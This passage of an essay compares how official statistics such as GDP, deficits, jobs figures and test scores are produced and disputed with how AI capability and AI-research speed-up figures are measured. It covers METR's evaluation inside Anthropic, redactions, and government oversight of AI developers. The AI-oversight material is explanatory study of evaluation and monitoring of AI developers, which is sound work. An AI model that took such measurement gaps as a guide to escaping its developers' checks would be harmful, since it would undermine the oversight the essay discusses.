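
debt ÷ GDP ≈ deficit ratio ÷ yearly growth of GDP in current prices = 3% ÷ 5% = 60%.

The debt limit of 60 per cent of GDP was about the average debt of the member states at the time, and growth of 5 per cent, including inflation, seemed reasonable. At that growth rate, a deficit of 3 per cent of GDP, the other limit, keeps debt at about 60 per cent. With growth of 3 per cent, the same deficit leads to a debt of about 100 per cent. The two limits are therefore consistent only at the growth rate assumed when they were set, and neither has changed since.

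Other governments also adopted numerical limits. *European Fiscal Rules Require a Major Overhaul*, by Darvas, Martin and Ragot, counts 5 countries with fiscal rules in 1990 and 96 in 2015. Most of the rules cap a total and let politicians decide how to spend within it.

A ratio can pass a limit because of either of its two numbers. A country with a deficit of 31 billion and a GDP of 1,000 billion is in breach, because

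31 ÷ 1,000 = 3.1%.

If its statisticians then revise GDP to 1,040 billion, the breach disappears, because

31 ÷ 1,040 = 2.98%.

Any upward revision of GDP above 3.3 per cent would have brought the deficit under the limit, even though the government was borrowing as much as before and had no more tax revenue. The American revision of 2013 was larger. In 2006 Greece announced that its GDP was about 25 per cent higher than it had reported, partly because of a new estimate of the underground economy. Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, checked the work and accepted an increase of less than 10 per cent.

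### France and Germany in 2003

Germany had insisted on strict enforcement of the deficit limit before it gave up the Deutschmark. In 2003 both Germany and France exceeded the limit for the second year running, with deficits of about 4 per cent of GDP. Nobody disputed the figures. The Commission recommended moving both countries a step closer to sanctions, but in November the finance ministers failed to reach the majority needed to adopt the recommendations and suspended the procedure.

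The EU Court of Justice annulled the suspension in 2004, but it could not make ministers vote for the Commission's recommendations. In 2005 the governments gave themselves more exceptions and longer deadlines. Portugal, which had cut its spending after breaching the limit a little earlier, had reason to regret complying. Enforcement of the rule, which had looked automatic, depended on a vote among governments that might be the next to breach the limit.

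A 2024 reform kept both limits but changed what the EU monitors each year. Each government now agrees a path for its spending over four years, or up to seven if it promises reforms and investment. The path excludes interest payments and unemployment spending caused by a recession. Monitoring spending is fairer in one respect, because a government can control its spending more easily than its deficit, which grows when a recession reduces tax revenue. But the Commission bases each path on a forecast of the country's debt, and the forecast depends on assumptions about growth and interest rates that few voters could check. A simpler rule also applies to countries with debt above 90 per cent of GDP, which must reduce that ratio by an average of at least one percentage point a year.

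### How Greece reported its deficit

Greece joined the euro in 2001 after reporting a deficit of 1.8 per cent for 1999. In 2004 Eurostat reviewed the figures, put the 1999 deficit at 3.4 per cent, and found that Greece had been above the limit in every year since 1997. Officials had, for example, recorded military equipment late and overstated the surplus of the social security funds.

Greece also used currency swaps to lower its recorded debt. Some of the debt was in dollars and yen, and in 2001 Goldman Sachs arranged swaps that converted it into euros at an invented exchange rate. Suppose a government owes $900 million when a euro is worth $0.90, so the debt is €1 billion. The bank agrees to supply the dollars when the debt falls due and to accept €900 million in return, as if a euro were worth a dollar. The recorded debt falls by €100 million. The bank has in effect lent the government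 that sum, and the government repays it with interest through higher payments over the following years.

The Greek swaps hid about €2.4 billion of debt. European accounting rules at the time did not clearly treat such contracts as loans, and in 2008 Greek officials told Eurostat that Greece had none. The swaps became the best-known part of the story, but the 2009 deficit mattered much more. The swaps lowered the reported debt by only 1.6 per cent of GDP, leaving it above 100 per cent.

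| When reported | Greek deficit for 2009, share of GDP |
|---|---|
| Spring 2009 (forecast) | 3.7% |
| October 2009 | 12.5% |
| April 2010 | 13.6% |
| November 2010 | 15.4% |

Some of the increase was real, since the first figure was a forecast and the economy shrank during an election year. But Eurostat also found deliberate misreporting and political interference in the statistics. Investors began demanding much higher interest, and in May 2010 Greece had to accept €110 billion in emergency loans from the other euro countries and the International Monetary Fund (IMF).

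Member states refused to give Eurostat auditing powers in 2005, after the first Greek revision, but agreed to do so in the summer of 2010. Eurostat can now inspect the accounts of ministries, local governments and other public bodies when it doubts a country's figures, and since 2011 the EU has been able to fine a euro country up to 0.2 per cent of GDP for misreporting. The first such fine, about €19 million, was imposed on Spain in 2015 because the region of Valencia had concealed health spending. A year later the finance ministers set Spain's fine for the deficit itself at zero.

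### The prosecution of Andreas Georgiou

The European creditors wanted accurate figures, and in August 2010 Andreas Georgiou, a statistician at the IMF, became president of a newly independent Greek statistics agency, ELSTAT. He put the 2009 deficit at 15.4 per cent, partly by including loss-making state companies that his predecessors had left out. *The Kafkaesque adventure of former ELSTAT president Andreas Georgiou* (2025), an opinion piece in the newspaper Kathimerini, notes that the European institutions and successive Greek governments fully accepted the data compiled under him.

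Greek prosecutors opened an investigation in 2011 and charged Georgiou in 2013, according to the chronology in Amstat News (2023), the magazine of the American Statistical Association. They alleged that he and two colleagues had inflated the deficit and so cost Greece €171 billion. This is hard to believe, because the reported deficit was already 13.6 per cent and Greece had taken the emergency loans before Georgiou started the job. Judges twice dismissed the charge, but the Supreme Court overturned both decisions. After the second reversal, eighty former heads of statistical offices protested in IAOS's *80 Former Chief Statisticians Condemn Prosecution of Andreas Georgiou*. Judges then cleared Georgiou for the third time, as the American Statistical Association's *Tentative Justice Won for Greece's Georgiou* reports.

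Georgiou faced a second charge, of publishing the deficit without a vote by ELSTAT's board. Under the European code of practice, the head of a statistical office alone decides on methods and publication, to keep a board from bargaining over a number. Three judges unanimously acquitted Georgiou in December 2016. After another trial, he received a two-year suspended sentence in 2017, and the Supreme Court upheld it. A former official whose figures Georgiou had criticized also sued him and won damages for "simple slander", an offence in Greek law that can consist of true statements. The Supreme Court annulled that judgment in 2023, as Amstat News reported.

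The same year, the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Greece had denied Georgiou a fair trial on the charge about the vote. The ISI (2025), an international association of statisticians, welcomed the Supreme Court's decision to reopen the case. In September 2026, fifteen years after the investigation began, the court annulled the conviction (Il Sole 24 Ore, *Grecia, l’uomo della verità sui conti assolto dopo 15 anni di persecuzioni*, 2026). The Greek site Bankingnews concluded that democratic decisions need real data, not data that officials have adjusted to political needs. James Cochran, writing in Amstat News, argued that institutions should protect statisticians well enough that they don't have to be heroes to be honest.

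Georgiou's deficit figures stood throughout because Eurostat, an outside body with legal powers, had audited them. The audits gave Georgiou himself less protection, and another statistician watching the case would have learned that correcting a deficit upwards could lead to fifteen years in court.

### Checking growth from space

Most governments have never faced an audit like Eurostat's. For Martinez (2022), in *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator’s GDP Growth Estimates?*, satellite images of lights at night served as an audit test. Places usually get brighter as their economies grow, and the lights are hard to manipulate. Martinez first established how reported growth goes with growth in lights in democracies. In autocracies, the same increase in lights went with more reported growth, which suggests that autocracies overstate yearly growth by about 35 per cent. A true rate of 4 per cent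 would thus become 5.4 per cent. After ten years of this, GDP on paper would be 14 per cent too high, because

1.054¹⁰ ÷ 1.04¹⁰ ≈ 1.14.

The gap remained after Martinez allowed for other reasons autocracies might use light differently, such as having more heavy industry or fewer connected villages. Its timing also points to manipulation. An earlier draft, *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Estimates?* (Martinez, 2017), found a larger gap in years of low growth, before elections, and after a country had become too rich for some foreign aid and so had less reason to look poor. In an interview with the Harris School of Public Policy, Martinez said the exaggeration is concentrated in public investment and government consumption, which outsiders cannot verify, and is largely absent from trade, where the other country also keeps records.

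The 35 per cent figure is an average, so it doesn't show that any particular government lied. Lights are also a rough proxy for output, since a software company may add a great deal to GDP without making a city brighter. They work as a check partly because governments gain nothing from them. If aid or loans depended on night lights, officials could inflate the measure by leaving street lamps on.

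### The dismissal of Erika McEntarfer

Martinez suggests that democracies exaggerate GDP growth less because courts, legislatures and the press restrain them. The Becker Friedman Institute's *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?* gives the Soviet Union as the opposite extreme, where the government executed the officials in charge of the 1937 census because it disliked the results.

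On 1 August 2025 the US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that employers had added only 73,000 jobs in July, and it lowered its estimates for May and June by a combined 258,000. President Trump fired the bureau's head, Erika McEntarfer, the same day and called the numbers "rigged" (Economic Policy Institute, *Firing BLS Commissioner Erika McEntarfer*). He had no evidence for the claim, according to *Veteran economist, insider Matsumoto wins Senate approval as BLS commissioner* (Mutikani, 2026).

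Revisions of this kind are normal. The bureau publishes a first estimate before all the employers in its survey have replied, then corrects it twice as late answers arrive. Once a year it also compares the survey with tax records that cover nearly every job. Waiting for complete answers would avoid most of the revisions, but the central bank and investors want the figure within days of the month's end. A large revision is therefore weak evidence about anyone's honesty, though it is easy to present as proof of manipulation.

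In August 2026 the Senate voted 51 to 47 to approve a successor, Brett Matsumoto, who had worked at the bureau since 2015. Mutikani thought the appointment might ease concerns about trust. Career staff still compile the figures, and there is no sign that anyone has altered them. But when an official can lose the job over an unfavorable number, people have less reason to believe favorable ones, even if they are accurate.

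### Better measures, and why GDP stayed

In 2008 the French president, Nicolas Sarkozy, asked the economists Joseph Stiglitz, Amartya Sen and Jean-Paul Fitoussi to lead a commission on what should supplement GDP. Their 2009 report recommended emphasizing household income over production and paying more attention to how income is distributed. It also recommended that governments ask people how satisfied they are with their lives, and track separately whether present living standards can last. The commission advised against combining these measures in one figure, which it compared to a dial that adds a car's speed to its remaining fuel and so doesn't help the driver.

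Since 1990 the UN has published a single figure, the Human Development Index, that combines life expectancy, schooling and income. Like an AI capability index, it needs weights. These determine how much extra schooling makes up for a shorter life. GDP has weights too, but they are mostly market prices, which no committee has to choose.

The UN's member states returned to the subject in their 2024 Pact for the Future, which called for a limited set of indicators that any country could use. In 2025 Secretary-General António Guterres appointed an expert group, led by the economists Kaushik Basu and Nora Lustig, to propose these indicators as a complement to GDP. Governments have to negotiate over the group's proposals.

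GDP is still used partly because it is good enough for several purposes. Governments repay debts out of taxes, which come mostly from the income that GDP measures, so in most countries it is sensible to measure the deficit against GDP. GDP is also correlated with much of what people value. The economists Charles Jones and Peter Klenow estimated living standards from consumption, leisure, life expectancy and inequality, and found that they are closely correlated with GDP per person across countries, though the two can differ widely for a particular country. Western Europe, for example, is much closer to the United States in living standards than in GDP per person.

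GDP also persists because so many institutions depend on it. Almost every country publishes it under roughly the same rules, many of them every quarter, and governments have written it into aid targets, defence commitments and loan agreements. Replacing it would mean renegotiating all of these, a larger version of the problem that kept mortgage lenders on an old credit score. Ireland has a better measure of its own economy and uses it at home, but the EU still compares Ireland's deficit and debt with GDP, and every member state would have to agree to change that.

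## Who produces AI capability figures and who can dispute them

Eurostat can inspect a ministry's accounts even if the government objects, but most outsiders who want to check an AI company's internal figures need the company's permission.

Developers run and pay for most of the tests on their unreleased models, and they decide what to publish. The public has learned about AI and its risks mainly from the companies, as Chan and Huamani (2026) note in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, an Associated Press story. Some outside organizations test models by agreement with the developers. METR has run trial risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, and gives technical help to the EU's AI Office. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) names two more evaluators, the biosecurity organization SecureBio and the consulting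 firm Accenture.

Academics write many of the benchmarks and can test any model on sale, but they rarely get access to one before its release. Government institutes can't count on early access either. Anthropic did not let Britain's AI Security Institute test its model Mythos 5.1 before release, according to *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026). A few days later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators a place inside it.

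### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR, one of those evaluators, investigated whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, and how much of any speed-up came from AI doing part of the research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked on this from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They studied benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and employees' use of AI, and conducted about fifteen interviews. METR is funded by donations and took no payment from Anthropic, but accepted free use of the company's models, mostly to analyse data.

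Brinsa (2026) writes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR got better access than it had expected, but that Anthropic could refuse individual requests. METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models whose scores it saw, so it could question Anthropic's interpretation of the scores but could not measure them again. It also learned when most Anthropic employees had begun using each model. Outsiders who only watch releases don't know these dates, which matter because a model that is never released may still help build the next one.

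In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (5 November 2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Most of the figures behind this conclusion come from Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

| Estimate | Pace compared with March 2024 to October 2025 |
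|---|---|
| Anthropic's models on its own index | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same, under other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier models may have been more capable than their scores indicated, in which case some of the later rise in scores does not reflect real improvement. Or other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks, which may make Anthropic's scores the better measure of capability.

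Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR's researchers were confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. They guessed that AI's help accounted for about 80 per cent of the current speed-up, though METR calls this guess substantially uncertain. On the simplest reading, the pace without that help would have been 1.2 times the old one, rather than double. Anthropic's threshold refers to a doubling that plausibly comes from automation, so the guess matters as much as the estimate of speed.

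### Evidence that readers cannot see

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted information and whether any findings depended heavily on it. METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for those conclusions. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, though some items were hard to describe without revealing them.

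Outsiders can fit a different trend to the index scores Kaplan published and compare the result with METR's, but they cannot assess the redacted evidence. A second opinion would be most useful on that evidence, because METR says that much of it has several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organizations were unsure how to combine it.

Redactions mattered less in METR's evaluation of GPT-5 a year earlier. Sato, who worked on it, listed what METR had left out, such as some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and said none of it affected the conclusions.

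Anthropic described its redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This is a good reason for redacting if you believe AI is advancing too fast. But the same redactions also protect trade secrets, and the company was about to sell shares to the public. Readers can't tell which motive led the company to make a doubtful redaction.

For example, the public version of the company's August risk report put the speed-up at less than a factor of 2 but left out the company's doubt about that figure. According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate just below 2, which the company thought was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". The public learned of that doubt in November because METR had read the private version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated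 R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR still agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low.

An invited evaluator can still openly criticize a developer's report. In May 2026 METR (2026) published a review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section of Anthropic's February risk report and found that the evidence did not adequately support the conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR thought the survey was weak evidence about the overall risk because the sample was small, the questions were coarse, and people are bad at answering such questions accurately. But METR stated in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that it had not examined whether Anthropic was right to leave internal evidence out of the report.

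Anthropic's criteria for independence rule out evaluators that hold shares in the company or depend on it. METR meets the financial part of these criteria better than an auditor who charges fees. But it depends on Anthropic for access, and an evaluator that wants access again has a reason to soften its criticism. METR's published criticism suggests that it has mostly resisted this pressure, though outsiders can judge only from what it publishes.

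### Anthropic's measures of pace

In September 2026, days after Amodei called for the industry to slow down, Anthropic proposed three numbers for tracking the pace of AI development. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers how much AI research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. According to Wheatley's *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (2026), Anthropic explained its methods in enough detail for other developers to copy them. Anthropic considers computing power one of the easiest inputs to verify.

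The figure that attracted attention was the 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development that Claude "leads", as the technology site Engadget reported in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026). Anthropic distinguishes work that AI leads from work in which it collaborates with people by who makes the important decisions, such as the direction of the research. Suppose Claude proposes ten experiments and a researcher approves all ten in a minute. One company might count this as collaboration and another as work led by AI. If a rule limited the share of work that AI leads, a company could stay under the limit by adding more such approvals.

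Anthropic chose the three measures, defined the categories, collected the data and published the first results. It plans to have embedded evaluators monitor the numbers, but they would be checking measures the company had chosen. Congress, by contrast, commissioned Kuznets's income figures to answer a question of its own. A legislature that commissioned figures on AI might ask different questions from Anthropic's, such as how many serious incidents a company had found and how long it took to report them.

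Even so, outsiders can do something with a company's own numbers. Anthropic had reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its staff merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, used this to estimate how much more a researcher gets done. In a simple version of such a calculation, research depends equally on code and on other work:

output = √(code × other work).

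If code grows eightfold and other work stays the same, output grows by a factor of √8 ≈ 2.8. If half of the new code is padding, useful code has grown only fourfold, and output doubles. Kwa assumed that the new code was as good and as concise as the old, and found more than a twofold increase under every model tried. Colleagues at METR disagree with the modelling, and outsiders can't inspect the code to check the assumption.

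### Tests presented as standards

Abdu and Jacobs (2026), in *AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor*, argue that AI companies gain authority for their own tests by describing them as technical standards. A standard is an agreed way of doing something technical, developed by experts in the subject and typically approved by a recognized body. For a bicycle helmet, a committee first decides how hard a blow the helmet must withstand, and a laboratory then hits helmets that hard. AI developers publish tests without any such agreement and can choose the ones that suit them. A company that writes a test for election misinformation or child safety may also come to seem an authority on the subject, even though its staff are experts mainly in AI.

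One of their examples is Amodei's testimony to a US Senate subcommittee, in which he compared AI with aeroplanes and cars, said that the science of testing AI was in its infancy, and asked for funding for measurement. Abdu and Jacobs read this as an argument for delaying regulation and keeping industry's technical experts at the centre of it. The testimony may have had that effect, but METR's wide intervals suggest that Amodei was right about the science. Abdu and Jacobs interpret company and government documents and don't try to measure how far these persuaded officials. They also acknowledge that powerful companies have bent formal standards to their own ends, so handing AI tests to a standards committee would not be enough.

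Developers can reasonably reply that nobody else has the access or as much of the expertise. Public benchmarks can't show how much AI is speeding up AI research, as Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* points out, so the evidence has to come from inside the companies. This is a good argument for having developers run tests and hand over the results, but not for letting them decide which results are acceptable.

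In OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra, the model sometimes refused a dangerous task, which left open whether it could have done it. OpenAI counted refusals as successes because it would rather overstate the model's abilities than miss one. Martino Lena thinks this is defensible but objects that OpenAI was not required to present it as a choice about which error is worse. A parole board makes the same choice when it sets a cut-off, and knowledge of machine learning doesn't settle which error is worse.

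### What governments can demand

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. Through its AI Office, it can demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures. Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside the leading companies. In practice, enforcement relies on a voluntary code of practice that companies sign so that officials will presume they comply. The code largely lets companies decide what counts as relevant or as an adequate justification. Martino Lena proposes that the AI Office keep a public list of where developers must make such judgements and require them to explain each one. Officials could then compare companies without deciding the right answers themselves.

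California's SB 53 relies on developers to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, and gives public bodies the job of verifying it. *Trust but Verify* (November 2026), from the Carnegie Endowment think tank, advises the state on how to do this. It recommends building up the organizations that can evaluate AI, making sure enough information about serious incidents reaches the government, and preparing for AI that fully automates AI research. The state still has to decide how detailed companies' safety frameworks must be.

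Companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence have pledged to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that talk of auditing is premature. A financial auditor checks standardized claims by settled methods, but companies do not make standardized claims about losing control of AI, and nobody has a settled way to measure that risk. An auditor would have to make a private judgement about evidence the public cannot see. Cotra would rather the evidence were public, so that researchers could argue about it until they had methods worth enforcing.

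In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic now holds that transparency alone is no longer sufficient and that governments need a larger role. Jack Clark, one of its co-founders, had already made a similar argument. Whittlestone and Clark (2021) proposed that governments build the capacity to measure AI's capabilities and effects themselves, instead of depending on others for the information.

### How a statistical office differs

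A public body of that kind would resemble a statistical office. In the EU, the head of such an office has legal authority over its methods and publications. METR also controlled its methods and conclusions at Anthropic, but only by agreement, and it could not decide which evidence to publish. Legal authority didn't protect Georgiou, the head of Greece's statistical office, from prosecution, but it did mean that Greek ministers could not edit the deficit figure.

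Statistical offices also follow a common manual, so an economist in another country can see what they counted and object to it. METR publishes its method for time horizons, and Anthropic publishes its method for the three measures of pace, but other developers can count differently or not at all.

Many statistical offices can legally compel companies to answer their surveys, whereas METR had to ask companies to cooperate. The AI Office's new powers are closer to Eurostat's, at least formally.

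Credit bureaus are a better model for the right of reply than statistical offices, because they have to investigate when someone disputes an entry, whereas nobody can appeal against a GDP figure. Anthropic could ask METR to make cuts before publishing, and any developer can answer an unfavourable evaluation in public. But people a mistaken estimate could harm have no right to see the evidence or to have it reviewed.

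The comparison with GDP fails in two respects. National accountants mostly add up payments, which have a common unit, while capability has no natural unit. The accountants have also had decades to settle the hard cases, whereas capability tests can be out of date within months.

Statistical offices also protect companies' secrets by publishing totals, which works for thousands of bakeries but not for a handful of AI developers. If an office published the average research compute of two companies, each could double the figure, subtract its own compute and learn its rival's. A public evaluator would therefore have to withhold much of its evidence, as METR did, but a law could give a second team the right to examine the same files.

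## What happened when scores were dropped, and which safeguards helped

Credit scores, school tests and risk scores were all sometimes wrong, but so were the loan officers, teachers and parole boards who would otherwise have decided alone. Whether an institution was right to use a score depends partly on how well it would have decided without one.

### Formulas against experts

In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about twenty studies in which experts and a formula had predicted the same thing, such as whether a patient would recover or a prisoner would break parole. In all but one, the formula did about as well as the experts or better.

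In 2000 William Grove and colleagues published a meta-analysis of 136 studies in medicine and psychology that compared formulas with expert judgment. Formulas were about 10 per cent more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, they were clearly better in 33 to 47 per cent of the studies and clearly worse in 6 to 16 per cent. More experienced experts had no advantage, and experts did worse relative to formulas when they had interview information. Formulas also cost less, which favours them in practice when accuracy is equal.

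Meehl also described when an expert should overrule a formula. If a formula gives a man a 90 per cent chance of going to the cinema tonight, anyone who knows that he has just broken his leg can make a better prediction. But people who are free to make exceptions tend to make too many.

An average like this treats all errors alike, so a formula that makes fewer mistakes overall could still miss more of the dangerous cases. The studies also mostly applied formulas to people who had no reason to manipulate the results, so they are weak evidence about a score that has been deciding loans or school closures for ten years. And someone had to fit each formula to known outcomes. Nobody has a record of which AI models went on to cause epidemics, so we can't assume that a threshold for biological weapons has the advantage that Meehl and Grove found.

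### Colleges without the SAT

Some American colleges stopped requiring the SAT or ACT decades ago, and most of the others did so in 2020, when the pandemic closed test centres. Under a test-optional policy, applicants decide whether to send their scores.

Dartmouth College asked four of its professors to study the results. *Report From Working Group on the Role of Standardized Test Scores* (Cascio, Sacerdote and colleagues, 2024) compared two years in which Dartmouth required scores with two in which it did not. Among students who enrolled, SAT scores explained 22 per cent of the variation in first-year grades, high school grades explained 9 per cent, and the two together explained 25 per cent.

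In the years when scores were optional, 46 per cent of applicants asked Dartmouth not to consider a score. About 5,000 of these 26,000 applicants had already sent one, which admissions officers ignored but researchers could later see. *How Test Optional Policies in College Admissions Disproportionately Harm High Achieving Applicants* (Sacerdote, Staiger and Tine, 2025) used these scores to compare applicants who had done equally well on the test. Among high scorers from less advantaged backgrounds, Dartmouth admitted 10.2 per cent of those who reported their scores and 2.9 per cent of those who didn't.

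These applicants had misjudged how Dartmouth would read their scores. The college compares each score with others from the same school, so 1400 is impressive from a school where three-quarters of pupils score below 1200. But applicants could see only the published range for Dartmouth students, in which 1400 looks weak. Cascio and colleagues estimated that about 1,000 less advantaged applicants a year withheld scores above 1400. Applications rose by 35 per cent under the policy, but the share from less advantaged applicants fell from 25 to 20 per cent.

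The admission figures depend on the 5,000 applicants being typical of everyone who withheld a score. Applicants who withhold a good score may have weaker applications in other ways, which would exaggerate the benefit of reporting it. Nearly everyone at Dartmouth had excellent school grades, so grades could explain little of the difference between students. At a college with a wider range of students, grades would probably predict more.

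The Berkeley economist Jesse Rothstein raised a deeper objection in November 2026, when he told the University of California's governing board that "the SAT derives its predictive power by measuring student background". The economist John Friedman replied at the same meeting that the gaps in scores reflect unequal schools and surroundings, not bias in the test, according to the Daily Bruin's *UC Regents hear research on standardized testing requirements, diversity* (2026). Among the university's applicants in 2016, race, family income and parents' education together explained 43 per cent of the variation in SAT scores and 11 per cent of the variation in school grades. But at Dartmouth the SAT also predicted grades among less advantaged students alone, so background can't be the whole explanation. Without scores, Dartmouth would also have relied more on school counsellors' recommendations,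 which favour richer applicants and don't predict college grades.

### What happened in California

The University of California went further than Dartmouth and stopped considering scores altogether, starting with students entering in 2021. A university task force had warned in 2020 that more students might drop out and first-year grades might fall. Zinshteyn (2026) reports in *The UC got rid of the SAT in admissions* that neither happened. The University of California Office of the President's *Admission Outcomes and First- and Second-Year Performance of Freshman Cohorts* (2025) compared three classes admitted with scores and three without. About 92 per cent of students returned for a second year both before and after the change, and racial diversity changed little overall, but grades in mathematics and statistics fell.

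Dropout rates and grades may be poor measures here, because a university can give struggling students more help or its professors can mark more gently. The University of California's San Diego campus had a more direct measure, its mathematics placement test. Between 2020 and 2025, the number of new students whose mathematics was below high-school level rose nearly thirtyfold, according to UC San Diego's *SAWG Report on Admissions*. Seventy per cent of them, or about one in twelve of the entering class, were below even middle-school level. The test was in effect a check on the students' school grades, which had been rising for years. By 2023, more than half of the university's applicants had an average above 4.0, which is possible because advanced courses earn extra points.

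One critic suggested that the placement test had become harder because students could no longer use calculators in the same way. The UCSD Department of Mathematics' *Math Placement Data and Early Math Courses* says this change played at most a minor part. The other causes are harder to separate because they all came at about the same time. San Diego's working group blamed the loss of the SAT, the pandemic, grade inflation and more admissions from under-resourced schools. Some 3,000 current and former professors want the tests back, and the university's academic senate is due to make a recommendation by June 2027.

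The most selective private universities have decided to require test scores again. Columbia, the last Ivy League university to do so, announced its decision in June 2026 (Leton, 2026, *Columbia becomes last Ivy to reinstate standardized test scores requirement post-COVID*, Columbia Spectator). The University of Notre Dame followed in September (*Notre Dame to reinstate standardized testing requirement for fall 2028 applicants*). Most colleges still don't require scores. FairTest, a group that campaigns against the tests, counts 2,021 of 2,182 colleges that will not require them for autumn 2027 (*Overwhelming Majority of U.S. Colleges and Universities Remain ACT/SAT-Optional or Free*, 2026). Only one more college requires them than a year earlier. This split makes sense if scores are most useful to colleges that have to choose among thousands of applicants with nearly perfect grades.

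### Jobs without credit checks

Some American states barred most employers from checking applicants' credit reports, hoping to help people with poor credit, especially minority applicants, whose credit is worse on average. Bartik and Nelson (2025), in *Deleting a Signal*, found that the bans instead made Black job-seekers 3 percentage points less likely to find work. They compared workers before and after the bans, across states, and between covered and exempt jobs. In the working-paper version, they also found that Black workers hired under a ban were 4 percentage points more likely to lose the job involuntarily.

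Their explanation is that employers learn less from interviews with Black applicants, so other evidence matters more. Suppose an employer hires only people with at least a 75 per cent chance of doing the job well. Of 100 applicants, 60 would do well, but the employer can't tell from the interviews which ones. Without credit reports, each applicant has a 60 per cent chance, so the employer hires nobody. With reports, the employer can see that 40 applicants have clean credit. Of those 40, 32 would do well, or 80 per cent, so the employer hires them all. The group gets more jobs when the employer uses credit reports, even though the reports count against the other 60 applicants.

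Most of the bans took effect during or soon after the 2008 recession, which hit Black workers especially hard. States with bans may have recovered differently from other states, which would distort the estimate, though the comparison with exempt jobs should remove some of that error. An earlier version of the study, whose abstract appears in Public Citizen's *The racial effects of pre-employment credit screening*, estimated that job-finding fell by 7 to 16 log points, or roughly 7 to 15 per cent. This is consistent with the later estimate, since a drop of 3 percentage points from a job-finding rate of 25 per cent is a fall of 12 per cent.

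Other researchers found that the bans helped the people they were meant for. In *Who Benefits from Bans on Employer Credit Checks?*, Friedberg, Hynes and Pattison (2021) found that bans raised the chance of finding a job by about 28 per cent for unemployed people who had recently had trouble paying their bills. The research brief *No More Credit Score* reports that employment rose in neighbourhoods with average credit scores below 620 but fell, in relative terms, where the average was between 630 and 650. A Boston Fed summary of *“No More Credit Score”: Employer Credit Check Bans and Signal Substitution* adds that employers began asking for more education and experience, and that the changes left Black workers and people under 22 relatively worse off.

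These findings can all be true. The bans seem to have moved jobs from people with middling credit to people with bad credit, and Black applicants as a group lost more than they gained. Employers kept choosing between applicants but used evidence that was easier to defend politically and sometimes less accurate.

### A limit that lasted

The blood-alcohol limit for drivers is a policy trigger that most people accept. In the late 1930s American doctors and safety officials proposed treating drivers as drunk at 0.15 per cent, or 0.15 grams of alcohol per 100 millilitres of blood. Researchers later worked out how crash risk depends on alcohol. In the early 1960s Robert Borkenstein led a study in Grand Rapids, Michigan, comparing the blood alcohol of about 6,000 drivers who had crashed with that of 7,600 others who were passing the same places at similar times. In the late 1990s Richard Blomberg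 and colleagues repeated the comparison in California and Florida.

| Blood alcohol | Crash risk compared with a sober driver |
|---|---|
| 0.05% | 1.4 times |
| 0.08% | 2.7 times |
| 0.10% | 4.8 times |
| 0.15% | 22 times |

States lowered the blood alcohol limit for drivers to 0.10 and then, under pressure from Congress, to 0.08, which applied in every state by 2005. Utah lowered its limit to 0.05 at the end of 2018. Its rate of fatal crashes fell by about 20 per cent between 2016 and 2019, compared with about 6 per cent in the rest of the country, though other causes could explain a change in one state over three years.

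Crash risk rises smoothly with blood alcohol, so the 0.08 limit is no more natural a boundary than a credit score of 620. The limit has held up better because a driver who wants to pass the test has to drink less, wait, or let someone else drive, all of which make the roads safer. Coffee doesn't lower a driver's blood alcohol, whereas paracetamol can lower a child's temperature. The police can also check a roadside reading with a better machine or a blood sample, and a suspect can have an independent laboratory do the same. The machines still have to be maintained, and in 2018 New Jersey's supreme court ruled out more than 20,000 breath tests because the state couldn't show that an officer had calibrated them properly.

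This kind of limit doesn't work for every drug. When Washington State legalized cannabis, it set a limit for drivers of 5 nanograms of THC, the main active ingredient, per millilitre of blood. But THC leaves the blood quickly while the driver is still impaired, and it can linger for days in regular users who are sober. In 2016 the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety concluded that such limits had no scientific support.

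AI thresholds are closer to the THC limit, because almost nobody has linked test results to harm. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 AI safety benchmarks and found that 79 per cent relied on pass or fail rates. Only 36 distinguished between more and less severe harm, and only 14 of those gave a principled reason for their scale. Yu and colleagues suggest at least adjusting for how often people make each kind of request:

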